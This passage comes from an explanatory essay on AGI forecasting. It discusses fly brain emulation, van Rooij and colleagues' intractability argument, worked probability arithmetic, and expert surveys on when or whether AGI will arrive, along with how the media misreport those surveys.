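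Within days people were posting videos of the new fly brain playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a post on a neuroscience and AI blog, Mineault (2026) explains that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't run all the way from sensation to movement. The fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber learned a single track and makes little use of what it sees. In other projects, a separately trained program produces most of the behavior.

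A wiring map shows how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not how strong or fast they are, or how each neuron behaves electrically. The 2024 fly model gave every neuron the same properties and multiplied every connection count by one number that the researchers found by trial and error. Even so, when they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons a fly needs to start feeding.

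A very crude model got part of a fly's behaviour right, which is some evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's view that nobody can model such systems at any useful level of accuracy. But flies are a favourable case. Mineault points out that the brain's wiring is much the same from fly to fly and determines much of what flies do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning.

Emulation still requires some inference, because researchers have to estimate whatever the map leaves out. Zanichelli and colleagues say that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's settings. Researchers also need to switch particular neurons on and off and watch the effects, just as one has to flip a light switch to find out what it controls.

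Mapping a whole brain is also expensive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million and paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. AI has since made the tracing much more accurate, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent zebrafish maps at roughly $100 per neuron, down from about $16,500 for the first worm map. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The human map would also take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. These obstacles make emulating a human brain infeasible at present, but not impossible.

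The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly are three to eight years away, and that a human emulation is probably a few decades away. One of the institute's researchers is an author of the 2025 report. Eon is much more optimistic and plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Copying the neurons and their connections might be enough, or researchers might also have to include hormones, other brain cells and the chemistry inside each synapse. They can test this in worms and flies by adding one kind of detail at a time and checking whether the model performs better in situations it wasn't fitted to. A fairly coarse model of a whole fly that behaved like a fly in new surroundings would seriously weaken Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Their view would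 look much stronger if models kept failing however much detail researchers added.

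## What each claim implies for forecasts of AGI

A forecast of AGI gives the probability that somebody will build it by a certain date. The narrow claim rules out only one route to AGI, whereas the broad claim rules out all of them. Van Rooij and colleagues go beyond the narrow claim, using their theorem to argue that the chance of building anything like a human mind in a machine is close to zero for decades.

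### From "no guarantee" to "astronomically unlikely"

Van Rooij and colleagues first conclude that AGI is not inevitable, because no fast method is guaranteed to produce it. This step is sound if the theorem applies to the task that engineers face, but it hardly affects a forecast. A football club has no method that is guaranteed to produce a goal this season, but it will very probably score one. Similarly, the conclusion about AGI rules out a probability of 100 percent, but it is as compatible with 95 percent as with 5 percent.

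Van Rooij and colleagues then take a much larger step, writing that any AI system made in the next few decades or so is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They reason that every real AI comes from either a fast method or a slow one that was stopped early. Neither kind solves the intractable problem, so they conclude that the resulting AI must be full of errors.

The conclusion doesn't follow. As with SAT, a method that fails on some instances may still do well on the ones that matter. A search that stops early can still succeed, too. Suppose a cleaner has lost a ring in one of a hotel's 1,000 rooms and has time to search only 200. She can't be sure of finding it, but she has a 20 percent chance if she picks rooms at random, and a higher chance if she remembers which floor she was on.

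Under the theorem, success is improbable only if human behaviour is a source that fast methods can't learn. Even then, the theorem gives no figure for the situations people actually face. It implies that for every bound like 1/n or 1/n², a method's chance of success falls below that bound at some situation lengths n, but it doesn't specify which lengths.

Nobody has shown that human behaviour is such a source, and this uncertainty limits how low a forecast can reasonably go. Suppose a forecaster would give learning from human data a 40 percent chance of producing AGI if human behaviour is learnable, and no chance if it isn't. If she is 90 percent sure that it isn't, her forecast for this route is 4 percent. If she is 99 percent sure, it is 0.4 percent. For a forecast of one in a billion, she would have to put the chance that human behaviour is learnable at one in 400 million. It would be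 strange to be that confident about an open question, or about NP ⊄ BPP, the unproven assumption behind the theorem.

### A worked forecast

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that if neither claim is true, systems that learn mostly from human data have a 40 percent chance of reaching human level by some date, and all other routes together have a 20 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 52 percent.

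If the narrow claim is true, the first route is closed and the forecast is 20 percent. If the broad claim is true, the forecast is zero. Most people aren't certain of either claim, so they have to weigh the three cases. A forecaster might give 65 percent to neither claim, 30 percent to the narrow claim only, and 5 percent to the broad claim. Her forecast is then

0.65 × 52% + 0.30 × 20% + 0.05 × 0% ≈ 40%.

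The forecaster's estimate falls by 3.2 points for every ten percentage points of belief she moves from "neither" to the narrow claim, and by 5.2 points if she moves them to the broad claim instead.

Confusing the two claims distorts forecasts most for someone who finds the arguments convincing. If she is 95 percent sure of the narrow claim and assigns the other 5 percent to neither claim being true, her forecast for AGI should be about 22 percent, but it will be less than 3 percent if she takes the same arguments to establish the broad claim.

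The routes may not be independent. If learning from human data proved hopeless, money and researchers would move to the other routes, which might raise the chance that those routes succeed from 20 to 30 percent. But many systems on those routes start from models trained on human text. If the same obstacle also made these models poor starting points, the chance might instead fall to 10 percent. The table shows the effect of these two changes and two others, with the weights kept at 65, 30 and 5 percent.

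| Change to the example | Neither claim | Narrow claim only | Broad claim | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Other routes rise to 30% if the first closes | 52% | 30% | 0% | 43% |
| Other routes fall to 10% if the first closes | 52% | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Mixed systems count as other routes | 52% | 47% | 0% | 48% |
| A much later date | 94% | 70% | 0% | 82% |

The narrow claim, read strictly, doesn't cover the systems in the fourth row, which learn from human text and then by reinforcement learning. Suppose the forecaster gives systems that learn only from human samples a 10 percent chance and groups the mixed systems with the other routes, at 47 percent. Her total is still 52 percent if neither claim is true, but the narrow claim now lowers it by only about five points. So the effect of the narrow claim on a forecast depends heavily on how much the forecaster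 thinks reinforcement learning adds to what a model learned from people.

In the last row, the two routes have chances of 80 and 70 percent because engineers have had much longer to work on them. The narrow claim removes about a quarter of the total, compared with more than 60 percent at the earlier date. If the other routes eventually work, the narrow claim mostly implies that AGI will arrive later. The broad claim rules out AGI at every date, so someone who gives that claim a 5 percent chance of being true can never put the chance of AGI above 95 percent.

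A forecaster can also easily count the same doubt twice. The 40 percent for the first route has to be her estimate assuming that neither claim is true. If it already allows for the chance that the narrow claim is true, she shouldn't apply the 65 percent weight to it. An overall chance of 40 percent would imply a chance of about 62 percent if the route is open.

### What experts think about the routes

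AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About two thirds worked mainly in academia, and a fifth were students. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76 percent considered "scaling up" current AI approaches "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. That may not be 76 percent of all 475, because people chose which topics to answer questions on. For example, just over 55 percent answered the questions about reasoning, and 31 percent those about embodied AI.

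The scaling question doesn't match either claim. Current approaches already included reinforcement learning, so doubting them means doubting more than learning from human samples. But scaling up means making existing methods bigger, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new kind of network to learn human-level cognition from the same text. The meaning of "current AI approaches" also changes quickly, and people who answered the question today would have different systems in mind than when AAAI published the report in March 2025.

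Other results in the report suggest that many respondents expect a different approach to work. Among those who answered the questions about reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning must be symbolic. That supports hybrid systems of the kind Marcus recommends. The chapter on embodied AI, which Alan Mackworth chaired, says that nobody can yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to doing so.

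When the question covers every route, experts are much more confident. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey from April and May 2026. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. They estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. To count, a system on the market has to meet two conditions:

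- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median answer was 80 percent for both experts and superforecasters. If it happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying the experts' 80 percent by their 50 percent chance of arrival by 2050 gives a rough overall chance of 40 percent by that year.

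One person could agree with the majority in both surveys without contradicting herself. If she gave scaling a 10 percent chance of producing AGI before 2100 and all other routes combined a 78 percent chance, and treated the two as independent, her overall probability of AGI before 2100 would be about 80 percent.

The 80 percent is a forecast of what panelists will say, which may differ from the probability that AGI will exist. A system might meet the definition while half the panel disputed it, or the panel might agree before any system met it. The definition is demanding in some respects, since a machine could do everything an average person can and still fall short of the best professionals, but a machine that met it might be unable to make a bed. The definition avoids one difficulty with van Rooij and colleagues' prediction because it concerns what a system can do, not whether the system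 resembles a human mind.

People have disputed how to interpret this panel's earlier answers. One commenter in the forum discussion *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that an earlier question's baseline scenario was already too optimistic. Panelists might have forecast slower progress if the institute had asked the question differently.

But on at least one measure, the panel seems to have expected too little. It forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, 18 minutes short of the median forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

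The wording of a survey question can affect the answers more than any of the changes in the worked example. The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers when machines will outperform people at every task, and also when every occupation will be fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that its 2023 survey gave a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. In the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, those dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

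A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the date forecast for all jobs should be no later than the date for all tasks. It was 56 years later, and the researchers aren't sure why. Only about 10 percent of the people they invited replied. These surveys are therefore a poor source of exact dates, though they show that both dates have moved closer to the present.

### How many say "never"

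None of the figures above shows how many experts believe the broad claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's median leaves a 20 percent chance that there will be no agreement before 2100 that AGI has arrived. That could be because AGI can't exist, but also because it arrives in 2130, costs too much to run, or never gets built because governments forbid it.

In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked the question more directly in a small survey of 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Only four respondents (3.9 percent) said AGI can't be achieved, but 52.4 percent said it needs a fundamental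 breakthrough. Another 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 percent thought they might be.

About 13 times as many researchers doubted the present methods as doubted AGI itself. Someone can think AGI needs a breakthrough without accepting the narrow claim, since the breakthrough might be a better way to learn from human data. The sample is also small. Even if these 103 people were a random selection of AI researchers, the true share who say "never" could easily be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent. It is also puzzling that 23 people said AGI already exists, but only 20 said current methods are enough to reach it.

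An older survey shows how much the meaning of "never" depends on the question. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report answers that they collected from 170 experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For each percentage, respondents could choose "never":

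| Probability of such machines | Respondents who said it would never be this high | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 7 | 4.1% |
| 90% | 28 | 16.5% |

Someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that people will eventually build such machines has to answer "never" in the last row. Only the two people in the first row clearly come close to making the broad claim. A headline that 16.5 percent of experts think human-level AI will never happen would be wrong about most of that 16.5 percent.

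Surveys of AI researchers may also miss people who hold the broad claim. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. Several of the broad claim's best-known defenders are philosophers or biologists, who would rarely be invited. A low share of "never" answers therefore shows that the claim is unpopular among people who work on AI, but it doesn't refute the arguments for the claim.

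### How doubt about a route gets reported

News coverage of the AAAI survey changed either the scope or the strength of the result. The Decoder's headline refers to "language models", although the question covered current AI approaches in general. Landymore's article for Futurism keeps the survey's wording in the text, but the headline calls scaling a "dead end", and a picture caption says most researchers think it "won't" achieve AGI. Scaling could be insufficient by itself and still supply a component of a system that achieves AGI.

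Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributes its headline claim to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers. The panel had 24 members, and the hundreds were survey respondents. The headline also replaces AGI with "human-like AI", which is a different goal.

None of these articles says that AGI is impossible, but a reader who remembers only "dead end" or "wrong path" won't know which question the researchers answered. The coverage of van Rooij and colleagues' paper went further. Computable, for example, says the paper explains why claims that AI will inevitably become smarter than people are exaggerated and will probably never come true. This turns a denial that AGI is inevitable into a prediction that it probably won't happen by any route. The forecaster's estimate in the worked example would be 20 percent under the first claim and almost zero under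 the second.
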